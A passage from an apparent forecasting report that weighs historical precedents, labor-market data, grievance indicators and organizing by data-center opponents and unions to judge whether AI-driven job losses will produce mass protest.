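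The effect of robots on protest is less well established than their effect on wages. Giuntella and Wang could measure it only by province, and mainland China has just 31. The slowdown in Chinese exports also led to strikes in some of the same years, and its effect may be hard to separate from that of robots. Most of the incidents were disputes at a single employer, and nothing in the study suggests that robots turned them into a national movement.

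Some workers did not see the machines as a threat. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reported that factories were still short of labor and that people could find other jobs fairly easily. Laborers near English manufacturing towns were in a similar position in 1830.

### Robots and voting in Europe

Research on robots in western Europe has concentrated on elections. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. They used age, sex, education and region to estimate which job each person would probably have held before robots spread. Had they looked only at current jobs, someone who delivers food but would once have worked in a car plant would have seemed unaffected. They then measured each person's vulnerability by combining the estimate with how easily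 machines could do that job and how quickly the country was adopting robots.

People more exposed to automation were more likely to vote for the radical right. Bocconi University, where the researchers worked, reports a gap of 3.5 percentage points between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. That is a large gap, because average support for these parties in the sample was only about 5%. In northern France in 2002, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points. The result held after the researchers allowed for hostility to immigration, traditional values and the effects of globalization.

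Left-wing parties, which usually promise more help to people who lose work, gained nothing. An earlier paper, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), suggests that weaker unions are part of the reason, because unions used to connect industrial workers with the left. Stanig told PsyPost that the team was collecting data to test this hypothesis.

The 2019 paper also reports that people exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and less confident that they could influence politics. Dissatisfaction might lead someone to protest, but low confidence discourages it. McAdam argued that movements grow when people come to believe that action can succeed. Voting requires little confidence, time or organization, but some people may not even vote. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) reports that the radical right attracts people who fear losing status, while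 those already in hardship become more apathetic, much as the villagers of Marienthal did.

This evidence does not show that people chose voting over protest, because Anelli and colleagues did not measure protest and could have missed an increase in demonstrations. The European Social Survey, one of their main sources, also asks people whether they have demonstrated in the past year, so researchers could run the same test on protest. Until someone does, forecasters have good evidence that automation changes votes in Europe but almost none on whether it leads people to protest.

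### Strikes in Hollywood and at American ports

In two recent American disputes that were openly about machines, a union acted before most of its members had lost anything. About 11,500 film and television writers began a 148-day strike on 2 May 2023. The actors' union, with about 160,000 members, joined them in July and struck for 118 days. Both unions wanted limits on AI and better pay, especially from streaming. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only five months before the writers walked out, so few of them could have lost work to it.

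The studios at first offered the writers annual meetings to discuss technology. In the final agreement, the studios accepted that AI could not be credited as a writer and that they could not force writers to use it. Actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves.

The International Longshoremen's Association broke off contract talks in June 2024 over a gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama, that processed trucks without its members. On 1 October about 45,000 dockworkers stopped work from Maine to Texas. They went back after three days with an offer of a 62% raise over six years, and negotiations over automation continued. The contract they approved in February 2025 kept a ban on fully automated terminals but allowed some new equipment, with job guarantees.

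The dockworkers had unusual power because a long stoppage would have held up much of the country's trade. They also had a political opening, since the presidential election was five weeks away and President Biden declined to seek a court order that could have sent them back to work for 80 days.

Ponticelli and Voth found no sign that unrest rises before the economy weakens, but these unions mobilized over losses that were still mostly in the future. They had staff who followed the technology and contracts that were about to expire. An expiring contract gives union members a set date for turning a vague fear into a demand, which people without a union don't have. Forecasters can look up that date years in advance.

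Even so, neither dispute would have counted toward the example question, which excludes strikes and picket lines. Only a fraction of the actors picketed in any one week anyway. Strong unions may make a strike over AI more likely but mass demonstrations less necessary, because their members can put pressure on employers without demonstrating.

### What a few cases can tell a forecaster

In the cases with the most open conflict, people either had few other ways to earn a living or had an organization that could act for them. The Swing laborers are the best example of the first condition, and the Hollywood and port unions are the best examples of the second. The speed and concentration of job losses probably mattered too. Caprettini and Voth point out that threshing machines took away the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties, whereas later technologies replaced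 smaller groups, such as telephone operators, more gradually.

AI could replace office workers as quickly as threshing machines replaced laborers, but the office workers may be scattered across many cities and have never met. They would also have no machine in a nearby barn to attack, and the closest equivalent, a data center, may be hundreds of miles away.

Only the Swing riots might have been large enough to meet the example question's threshold, and only after adjusting for population. A hundred thousand Americans are about 0.03% of the US population, equivalent to roughly 3,900 people in England in 1831. Aidt and colleagues counted 1,339 incidents of the types that usually involved ten or more people. If half of these incidents fell in the four busiest weeks, an average crowd of 23 would have been enough. It's less clear whether the riots' purpose would have qualified, since many crowds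 mainly demanded higher wages.

If Swing counts as a success, one of seven cases produced a qualifying movement: Swing, the Luddites, Swedish electrification, robots in China, robots in Europe, Hollywood and the ports. Even if these were a random sample of cases in which machines replaced workers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from under 1% to nearly 60%. The sample is far from random, because historians and economists study the Luddites for breaking machines, and nobody has listed the trades that disappeared quietly. Caprettini and Voth describe unrest over technological unemployment as rare so far.

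The precedents therefore give little reason to raise or lower the 1.5% starting probability. They are more useful for comparing places. If AI eliminates the same share of jobs in two regions, protest is more likely in the one where displaced workers cannot find other work. The risk in each region also rises once people nearby start protesting.

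## Measure economic grievance over AI

A forecaster watching for a movement over AI needs signs that appear before the first march, and can find them in employment data and surveys. By late 2026, employers were hiring fewer young people in several kinds of office work, and most people expected AI to threaten jobs. But researchers had found no mass layoffs they could clearly attribute to AI.

### Jobs lost and jobs never offered

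The most detailed evidence comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a large payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, then compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

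Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

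The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay did not change comparably, so a forecaster who watched only wages and layoffs would have missed the decline in hiring.

People who were never hired are harder to organize than people who were dismissed. Two thousand clerks laid off on the same day share a former employer and have coworkers' phone numbers. Graduates who would have become clerks apply separately, and most will never learn whether the jobs they wanted were automated. Their relative deprivation may be just as great, but they lack the ties that Tilly's definition of organization requires.

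Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The two groups had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed.

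Critics objected to the study as soon as its first version appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Later data count against some of the objections. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines were largest where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. A similar gap appeared in jobs that do not require a degree. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. AI is probably part of the cause, but the 19% does not measure the share of young people's jobs that AI has taken.

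### Why the studies differ

In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for falling youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The agency's earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI.

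In October 2026, France's central bank reported a result closer to the American one. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but the bank found no discernible fall in total headcount.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Hiring can fall sharply while headcount barely changes, because each year's recruits are a small part of a firm's staff. If a company with 1,000 employees cuts the number of beginners it hires each year from 50 to 40, that hiring falls by 20%, but after a year its headcount is only 1% lower than it would have been.

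The size of a gap also depends on the comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a large gap between young workers more and less exposed to AI, partly because the less exposed group did well. In Canada both groups struggled, which suggests causes that affected young people generally. TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, points to a larger supply of workers and to the fact that young people usually suffer most when jobs are scarce. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that the Canadian job market for young people had worsened markedly since early 2023, mostly for teenagers. By mid-2026 more than 20% of 15- to 19-year-olds in the labor force were unemployed. Few teenagers work as programmers or analysts, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason.

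The samples differ too. The American study left out part-time workers and firms that opened or closed during the period, and it overrepresents large employers and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a smaller gap in national surveys, but those surveys include few young people in any one occupation and could easily miss a moderate effect.

The Canadian evidence is also mixed. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, but workers already in those occupations were no more likely than others to leave or lose their jobs. However, the Bank measured changes from 2019, and any that occurred before ChatGPT's release cannot be attributed to it.

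None of these studies found a wave of layoffs, and in November 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs also judged that one had not arrived. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, and research could not yet determine the total effect on employment.

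### Speed and concentration

A sudden loss is more likely to cause protest than a gradual one of the same size, because people have less time to lower their expectations or find other work. The American gap has grown gradually, reaching 15% by July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and 19% by June 2026. It grew by a little under half a point a month until July 2025 and slightly more slowly after that, so its growth had not accelerated.

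Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and then 16%, using a method that adjusted for changes at individual firms. The latest version reports 19% using a simpler measure, so treating the three headline figures as a single trend would overstate how much the decline has grown.

The losses are concentrated among young workers but small compared with the workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. A shortfall of 21 percentage points in those occupations therefore comes to at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Threshing machines threatened a far larger share of workers in rural England.

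Where the losses fall may matter more than the national total. The Brookings Institution describes research by Manning and Aguirre (2026) on which places and groups are most exposed to AI and which could best adapt to job losses. Their approach can help a forecaster decide where to look, but high exposure means only that AI is predicted to be able to do the work. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that models differ widely in which occupations they rate as vulnerable.

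American law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, and state governments publish many of these notices. Several large notices in one city and occupation within a few months would be a serious warning. Notices would not show a slow decline in hiring, and they would miss many remote workers, who may live far from the office cutting staff.

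Genre and Parpais analyzed a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over three years. They were guessing about a fast-changing technology, but they did not predict a sudden shock to employment.

### What graduates expected

Gurr's theory suggests paying special attention to people who trained for careers that are now shrinking. Researchers could measure their disappointment directly by asking students what job and salary they expect, then asking the same people what they have a year after they graduate. The unemployment rate is a poor substitute, because a law graduate working in a shop counts as employed.

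The general figures for young people have been mixed. In Canada, youth unemployment rose sharply without a recession, which was unusual, but then fell from 14.6% in September 2025 to 12.6% in July 2026 (Business Data Lab, 2026). *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. That finding matters more for predicting further job losses than for predicting anger, since graduates may blame AI anyway.

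The size of the disappointment also depends on when people chose their careers. American students who started a four-year degree in September 2022 did so two months before ChatGPT came out, and many graduated in 2026. Students who started in 2026 had heard years of warnings about AI. If they expected less, the same weak job market would disappoint them less, and some would have avoided subjects that seemed threatened by it. The most disappointed generation may therefore already be looking for work. But if AI improves faster than new students expect, they could be disappointed as well.

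This indicator has an unusually long lead time, because students already enrolled in threatened subjects will graduate on known dates. Its weakness is that disappointment can fade, as it seems to have done in Marienthal, or lead people to retrain.

### Unfairness

People may accept a loss that everyone shares but resent one that makes somebody else richer. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% reported a promotion or other advancement they believed was related to AI.

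A ratio of three winners to each loser could make protest less likely, since workers who benefit from AI have less reason to join. It could also make the losses feel worse. A claims clerk who loses her job may find it harder to accept if a colleague was promoted for using the software that replaced her. The survey cannot show which reaction is more common.

Unfairness can also become a political issue without job losses. The Insider, a news site, reports that AI had not meaningfully raised unemployment in the United States or Europe, but that anxiety over inequality helped shape the 2026 American midterm elections. It also reports that AI makes office work more tiring by removing natural pauses in the day. Workers who keep their jobs may therefore have grievances too, which employment statistics do not measure.

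No standard statistic measures perceived unfairness. A forecaster could watch for companies that announce layoffs together with record profits, and for large differences in severance between firms. These conditions could make people angry, but they do not measure anger itself. News reports will also tend to cover the most shocking examples.

### Blame

Dixon's survey is also one of the few attempts to count people who blame AI for their own loss. About 160 million Americans work, so 3% of them would be nearly 5 million people. The margin of error is about one percentage point, and another 3 to 4% of workers were unsure.

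Survey estimates of rare experiences are especially sensitive to mistaken answers. If 1% of the people who had not lost a job to AI ticked "yes" by accident, they would account for about a third of all the "yes" answers. The survey also misses some people AI has harmed. Someone who was never hired because of AI has not lost a job, and someone whose manager blamed a reorganization for a layoff may not suspect AI.

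The reasons companies give for layoffs are a worse guide. A retailer with falling sales may blame AI for its layoffs because investors respond better to efficiency than to decline. A count of AI layoffs would then include jobs that AI did not replace. As Jedlička's argument implies, the announcement can still create a grievance if workers believe it.

Companies' willingness to cite AI as a reason for layoffs can also change. Wilkins describes technology executives retreating from dramatic predictions as public anger grows, in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going away, full stop", but more recently called "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long term. If employers become similarly cautious, the number of layoffs they attribute to AI could fall while the number it causes rises.

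Statements by displaced workers and their unions are a better measure of grievance than statements by employers. A demand aimed at one company or law is a stronger sign of mobilization than general complaints about technology, because it gives a crowd something to ask for. These statements can overstate how widespread the grievance is, since the most active unions and the angriest workers are the easiest to hear.

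### Worry, expected loss and willingness to act

Worry about AI and jobs is widespread. Wilkins cites a survey in which seven in ten Americans thought AI would make it harder to find work, and DG Trésor reports that 62% of French people think it puts jobs at risk. These are opinions about the economy in general, and people can hold them while feeling safe in their own jobs or after they have retired.

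*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* reports that many people fear losing their own jobs to AI, while a majority seems optimistic about its overall impact. Answers vary by age group and by how a survey presents the subject. A forecaster should therefore compare only surveys with identically worded questions, and should give more weight to a ten-point change in concern than to a high level of it.

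Even a large change in general worry may do little to help forecast protest. If seven in ten American adults are worried, that is more than 180 million people, about 1,800 times the weekly crowd of 100,000 that the example question requires. A rise to eight in ten would add millions of potential protesters to a pool that was already more than large enough. McCarthy and Zald's assumption looks right here, because a shortage of discontent does not explain the lack of mass protest.

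People who say they have already lost a job to AI are a smaller and more relevant group. Dixon's survey implies that there are nearly 5 million of them, so a crowd of 100,000 would be about 2% of the group. In 1933, groups that organized unemployed Americans had a core membership of less than 1% of the unemployed. The same rate today would give fewer than 50,000 core members. This is only a rough check, because sympathizers can also march and not all members turn out every week. But it suggests that displaced workers would need many allies to meet the threshold.

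Willingness to act is harder to measure, because saying you might protest takes no effort. The Hong Kong experiment suggests that two people who give the same survey answer may behave differently depending on whom they know. It is more useful to ask what people have done. A survey could ask whether they attended a demonstration over AI and work in the past year, and whether anyone they know did. Rising numbers would be good evidence, but they would come after the first protests, so they could not be used to predict them.

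### Could grievance be enough on its own?

The political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage has made the most developed case that AI is creating the conditions for political violence. In a 2026 article that Wilkins discusses, he argues that AI threatens educated workers' status as well as their income, and that companies adopt it faster than governments can provide retraining, benefits or legal protection. People may then conclude that they have no legitimate way to get help.

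He also describes an "accountability gap". When software replaces a worker, the decision may have passed through developers, managers and suppliers, none of whom chose that worker. In his account, the anger moves to people and places within reach. As executives hire more guards, the risk may shift to researchers, power substations or local politicians who approved a data center.

A forecaster could extend this into an argument that grievance alone might produce a mass movement. Most research on hardship covers shocks smaller than the one some AI executives predict. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay that quotes his warning, argues that the real political backlash has not begun. Displaced lawyers and programmers would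 also have skills, savings and professional contacts, so they might need little help from existing organizations. McCarthy and Zald themselves made an exception for times of crisis.

However, unemployment has reached that level before. It passed 25% in Spain and Greece after the 2008 crisis, and the increase in protest there did not last. Ponticelli and Voth also found no separate link between unemployment and unrest, which counts against the argument.

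The accountability gap may also make a mass movement less likely. A crowd of 100,000 needs a target that most of its members accept, which is harder to find when nobody seems responsible, while a lone attacker can choose any target he associates with his anger. Grievance alone more plausibly explains scattered violence than weeks of marches. The Swing riots fit this pattern, since acts by a few people spread more readily than larger gatherings did.

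Veilleux-Lepage describes grievance as a necessary condition, without claiming it is sufficient. He acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people share these frustrations, while fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over AI. He also presents his categories as a framework that still needs testing. Wilkins leaves out these caveats and mentions the April 2026 firebombing of Altman's home while discussing anger over jobs. But that attack is poor evidence of economic grievance, because investigators found writings by the suspect warning that advanced AI would probably lead to human extinction.

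Grievance alone could still be enough to cause sustained mass mobilization if AI displaced a much larger share of workers than any recession has, and did so within a year or two. No study has measured what people do after a shock like that.

### Which indicators to trust

No mass movement over AI and work exists to test these indicators on, so the lead times below are judgments based on the precedents and on how each quantity changes. The table lists the most reliable indicators first.

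| Indicator | Reading in late 2026 | Likely lead time | Reliability | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large layoffs in one occupation and region | No national wave | Weeks to months | Fairly high | Misses slow declines and people never hired |
| Displaced workers blaming the same employer, law or government | About 3% of US workers say AI cost them a job, with no clear shared target | Weeks to months | Fairly high, but rarely measured | The angriest people are easiest to hear |
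| Hiring of young people in exposed occupations | 19% US employment gap, growing slowly | One to three years | Moderate | Other causes can look like AI |
| Graduates' outcomes compared with their expectations | Weak entry-level hiring, few direct measurements | One to four years | Moderate | Expectations adjust |
| Perceived unfairness | Inequality is a political issue | Months to years | Low to moderate | May lead to votes instead of protest |
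| Employers' plans for staffing | Moderate cuts expected in France | Up to three years | Low | Firms are guessing |
| Layoffs that employers attribute to AI | Mostly finance and IT in France | Weeks | Low | Firms may name AI for cuts made for other reasons, or hide its role |
| General worry about AI and jobs | 62% in France, about 70% in the US | Unclear | Low | High even where nobody protests |

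The indicators with the longest lead times help identify which occupations and places to watch, while those near the top of the table are better reasons to change a probability. In late 2026 they gave no reason to treat AI as equivalent to a severe recession, so they don't justify raising the 1.5% starting probability for the example question. The clearest reason to raise it would be a rise in dismissals among experienced workers in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such rise nationally, but they cite suggestive evidence from Hyman and colleagues (2026) of higher layoff rates among exposed college graduates in California.

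## Measure organization and opportunity around AI

Displaced workers would need many allies to stage mass protests, and by late 2026 the most obvious candidates were Americans fighting the data centers that run AI. These opponents had hundreds of local groups and had just won dozens of local votes, but they complained mainly about electricity bills, water and land. People worried about their jobs had far fewer groups to join.

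### Signs of capacity

Repeat turnout is the most direct sign that people can keep a movement going. If a group brings out 5,000 people in March and again in April, that is better evidence of staying power than a single march of 10,000. It also helps to know whether the same people came back, because a movement that has to find a new crowd each month will eventually run out of recruits.

Dues-paying members are better evidence than names on a petition, because signing is free and members have to keep paying every month. Dues also pay for staff, who can book buses, get permits and phone people between marches. A strike vote shows that members are prepared to lose wages, but unions often hold these votes to strengthen their position in bargaining, and many are followed by a deal without a strike. A vote matters more when turnout is high and the contract is about to expire.

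Coalitions across causes can bring in people who have lost nothing. A joint statement by fifty organizations is weak evidence of a coalition, because signing it doesn't commit them to anything further. A shared budget, or a date on which they all ask their members to turn out, is stronger evidence.

Allies in office and approaching elections are harder to interpret because they can either convince people that protest will work or make it unnecessary. On Tilly's curve, protest is most likely when a government is partly open, so a governor who promises a hearing may encourage a march, while granting the whole demand would prevent it.

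### Local groups and blocked projects

The number of groups opposing data centers grew very quickly and then leveled off. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* gave an early count of at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. Fortune (2026) reports that the number rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March 2026, with groups in every state but one. Three months later, the number was 843.

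Local opposition disrupted fewer data center projects in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed between January and March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 projects worth $68 billion for the next three months, still more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. These totals combine cancellations with delays. The early count separated them, and delays made up $46 billion of its $64 billion.

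The fall does not necessarily mean that opposition was weakening, because local governments had started to restrict data centers before anyone proposed one, which leaves opponents with fewer projects to fight. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports 173 new moratoriums, or temporary bans, in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes one in Harpersville, Alabama, where the town had received no proposal but developers had contacted its neighbors. Independence County, Arkansas, also had no specific project to consider when it banned data centers through 2031 to protect its water supply.

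The number of groups is a poor guide to how many people they can bring out. To put 100,000 people on the streets in a week, 843 groups would need an average of about 119 each, and they would have to do it in four weeks out of eight to meet the example question's threshold. On 18 July, CoStar News reported thousands of protesters in at least 142 places, but reaching 100,000 would have required an average of about 700 per place. Online support is much larger. One petition against a project in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures, but many signers may live far from the site or never attend a meeting.

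### The ballot measures of 3 November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centers won 40 of them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and 77% of voters sided against data centers.

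The measures ranged from outright bans on large data centers to changes in zoning rules and challenges to particular rezonings. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, count at least 17 outright bans and report that 11 towns in Ohio passed total or near-total bans. *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) describes Ohio as the center of the campaign. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, helped ten cities and villages there add restrictions to their charters. Voters approved all ten, several with more than 70% of the vote.

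Sources disagree about the totals for data center ballot measures. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) puts the number of states at thirteen, and Bloomberg counted 46 measures that had passed or were about to pass. *Trump's AI push collides with data center backlash* (Long, 2026) counted only about 20 communities voting on whether to ban, pause or limit construction. A forecasting question about the next round of measures should name the list that will be used to resolve it.

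The 40 wins out of 41 cannot show how a vote would have gone elsewhere, because most of the places that voted had opponents organized enough to get a measure onto the ballot. The wins do show support across party lines, since 13 of the 20 communities in Long's count were in Republican-led districts. Results before November were similar, with voters choosing tighter limits on all four local measures decided by 11 August (Ballotpedia, 2026).

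A ballot campaign also requires some of the same skills as a protest movement, such as collecting signatures, meeting deadlines and persuading neighbors. But the campaign ends on a set date and most supporters only have to vote once, so a group that can win 70% of a town's vote may still be unable to get 1% of residents to march every week.

### After the vote

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on the same day. Edwards (2026) reports in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* that more cities moved toward data center bans the following week. The governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine had called for a pause in data center construction. In Georgia, Democrats took control of the commission that regulates electricity companies for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which utility bills were a major issue.

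The evidence that data centers decided these elections is weaker. Edwards cites a *Newsweek* analysis in which the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose. But CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026) reports that 80% of planned data centers were in predominantly Republican states. If the strongest supporters of construction were mostly Republicans, many would have lost in a strong Democratic year anyway. Rike and Buchanan cite an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said data centers played a large or decisive role in their choice, but people can have several strong reasons for a vote. In September, Data Center Watch had found only limited evidence that the issue consistently decided elections.

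The new allies may also disappoint their supporters. Gioino writes in *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (2026) that Democrats have to lower electricity bills without stopping the AI investment that is helping the economy. In Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), the law professor Aziz Huq argues that federal action is blocked for now and that states and cities will have to lead. Construction continued despite the moratoriums. This partial opening favors protest more than a complete victory would, because opponents have reason to think that pressure works and still have something to demand.

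### From electricity bills to jobs

Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters' stated concerns in November were energy bills, land use and local control. In *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together*, Kolhatkar (2026) also lists jobs, along with air, water and electric bills, among the things that data centers threaten. Cameron (2026) writes in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that employment fears partly fuel the opposition to AI. Neither Kolhatkar nor Cameron measures how many people at these protests came because of concerns about work.

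Blocking a data center does not protect local workers from being replaced by AI. A town that refuses to host one keeps its water and farmland, but a local insurer can still replace its clerks with software that runs in another state. Jobs may even be a reason for the town to accept the data center, since the developer can offer construction work as well as tax revenue. Data centers and job losses also often affect people in different places, since many new data centers are in rural areas and much of the office work exposed to AI is in cities.

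There are also reasons to think the cause could broaden. The same companies build the data centers and sell the software, so the two groups already share an opponent. Established organizations have also joined the local fights. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes how these fights re-energized the climate movement as national climate policy stalled. Data centers use a great deal of power, so opposing them fit closely with the movement's existing concerns. Layoffs would be further from the concerns of people who oppose data centers over water.

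Unfairness is probably the most promising link. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw "the same people who are closing our schools" giving billions to data centers. His complaint was about who gets public money, and it would apply equally to a company that receives a tax break and then lays off its staff. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, at a projected cost of about $3.3 billion, and its newly elected senator, James Talarico, wants to end the exemption.

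In the autumn of 2026, activists were still arguing for a broader movement, which suggests that they did not yet have one. Huq wants the opposition to go beyond the local level, and Common Dreams' *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election* (2026) calls for wider alliances. A forecaster should look for more specific changes, such as a data-center group demanding help for displaced workers or bringing its members to a protest outside an employer's office. Until that happens, opposition to data centers is mainly evidence that Americans will organize against AI when it affects their town.

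### Unions

Unions already have the members, dues and staff that a new movement would need. American unions had about 14.3 million members in 2024, so 0.7% of those members would make a crowd of 100,000. But only about 6% of private-sector workers belonged to a union, and membership is especially low in some of the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming.

Unions have mostly confronted AI at a single employer or in a single industry. Video game performers in SAG-AFTRA, the union that also represents Hollywood actors, struck from July 2024 to June 2025 over digital copies of their voices and movements. About 95% of those who voted approved the resulting contract, which requires companies to get performers' consent for such copies. In Berlin, TikTok moderators stopped work in July 2025 because the company planned to replace about 150 people with AI and outside contractors. In January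 2026, the union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea declared that no humanoid robot would enter the factories without its agreement.

The Berlin strike is the closest of these to a revolt by displaced workers, but it was very small. The video game strike shows that a union can keep up a dispute over AI for almost a year, but its members had power because studios needed their performances. A strike by moderators puts little pressure on an employer that no longer needs them. They may have to appeal to the public instead, which makes demonstrations more useful to them than to the performers.

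Unions have also turned to legislators. The California Labor Federation backed a bill to require human oversight when employers use software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reports that communities opposed to data centers turned to ballot measures across the country after Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium. Unions with money and lawyers could do the same, so a legislative defeat should raise a forecast of street protest only slightly.

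A stronger sign would be a national union federation setting several dates for marches against AI layoffs and paying for transport. Employers cited AI in 121,401 announced American job cuts between January and October 2026, according to Cameron. Even if all those cuts had gone ahead, more than four in five of the people dismissed would have to march to make a crowd of 100,000. Far fewer of them would have to march if union members joined them.

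### Marches on AI companies

Several campaign groups protest directly against the companies that develop AI. In July 2026, hundreds of people met outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). On 17 September, about two dozen people attended a "Stop the AI Race" rally in the same city, outside the annual conference of the software company Salesforce (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

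If 300 people marched in July, the September crowd was 8% as large. The comparison is rough because the September rally took place on a Thursday morning, when many people were at work, and different people may have organized it. Still, conditions looked favorable, because Dario Amodei had just endorsed slowing the AI race (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). Political opportunity theory would normally treat it as an opening when the head of a leading AI company publicly agrees with part of a movement's demand.

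The rally's name also suggests a different grievance. People who want to stop the AI race may fear unemployment, but may also fear that advanced AI will escape human control or kill people. Groups with these concerns can supply speakers, legal advice and experience to a movement over jobs, but they would add few marchers, since it would take hundreds of marches the size of July's to reach 100,000 people.

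### The French student protests

French high school students drew far larger crowds in the autumn of 2026. Their movement began around Paris in mid-September, and by 29 September they were blocking more than 300 schools and had joined a protest by public employees, according to Basta!'s *Plus de 300 lycées bloqués*. Euronews' *Nous ne lâcherons rien* (2026) reports more than 2,000 arrests by 2 October. On 6 October the interior ministry counted 256,000 demonstrators across the country, while student organizations claimed 450,000, according to Yaktu's *Avec 256 000 à 450 000 manifestants, la mobilisation lycéenne change d’échelle* (2026).

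Some commentators tied the protests to AI, but the students' demands were about a shortage of teachers, crowded classes, school buildings and Parcoursup, the state platform that allocates university places. The protests would therefore not count as AI protests in a question that classifies them by their organizers' main purpose. The students could still have been anxious about AI without including it in their demands, so the rest of the evidence also matters in judging whether AI contributed.

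Most of the evidence does not point to fear of AI as the main cause of the French student protests. *France's students in revolt* (Bouchardon, 2026) describes how the first blockades were in poorer towns near Paris, where schools were crumbling and short of teachers. If fear of AI had been the main cause, the protests would more likely have started among university students about to look for work in professions exposed to AI, but the movement was still trying to spread to universities in October. The government could also meet most of the demands by hiring teachers and repairing buildings, which would do nothing about AI.

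Parcoursup is the best argument for a connection to AI. Students who think fewer good careers remain may care more about getting into the right course, and Bouchardon mentions rising unemployment as part of the background. AI could have added to that worry. But France also had mass student protests in 2006, over a new employment contract for young workers, so a large student movement there can be explained without AI. A survey that asked students about AI before September and recorded who later joined the blockades would be much better evidence than commentary written afterwards.

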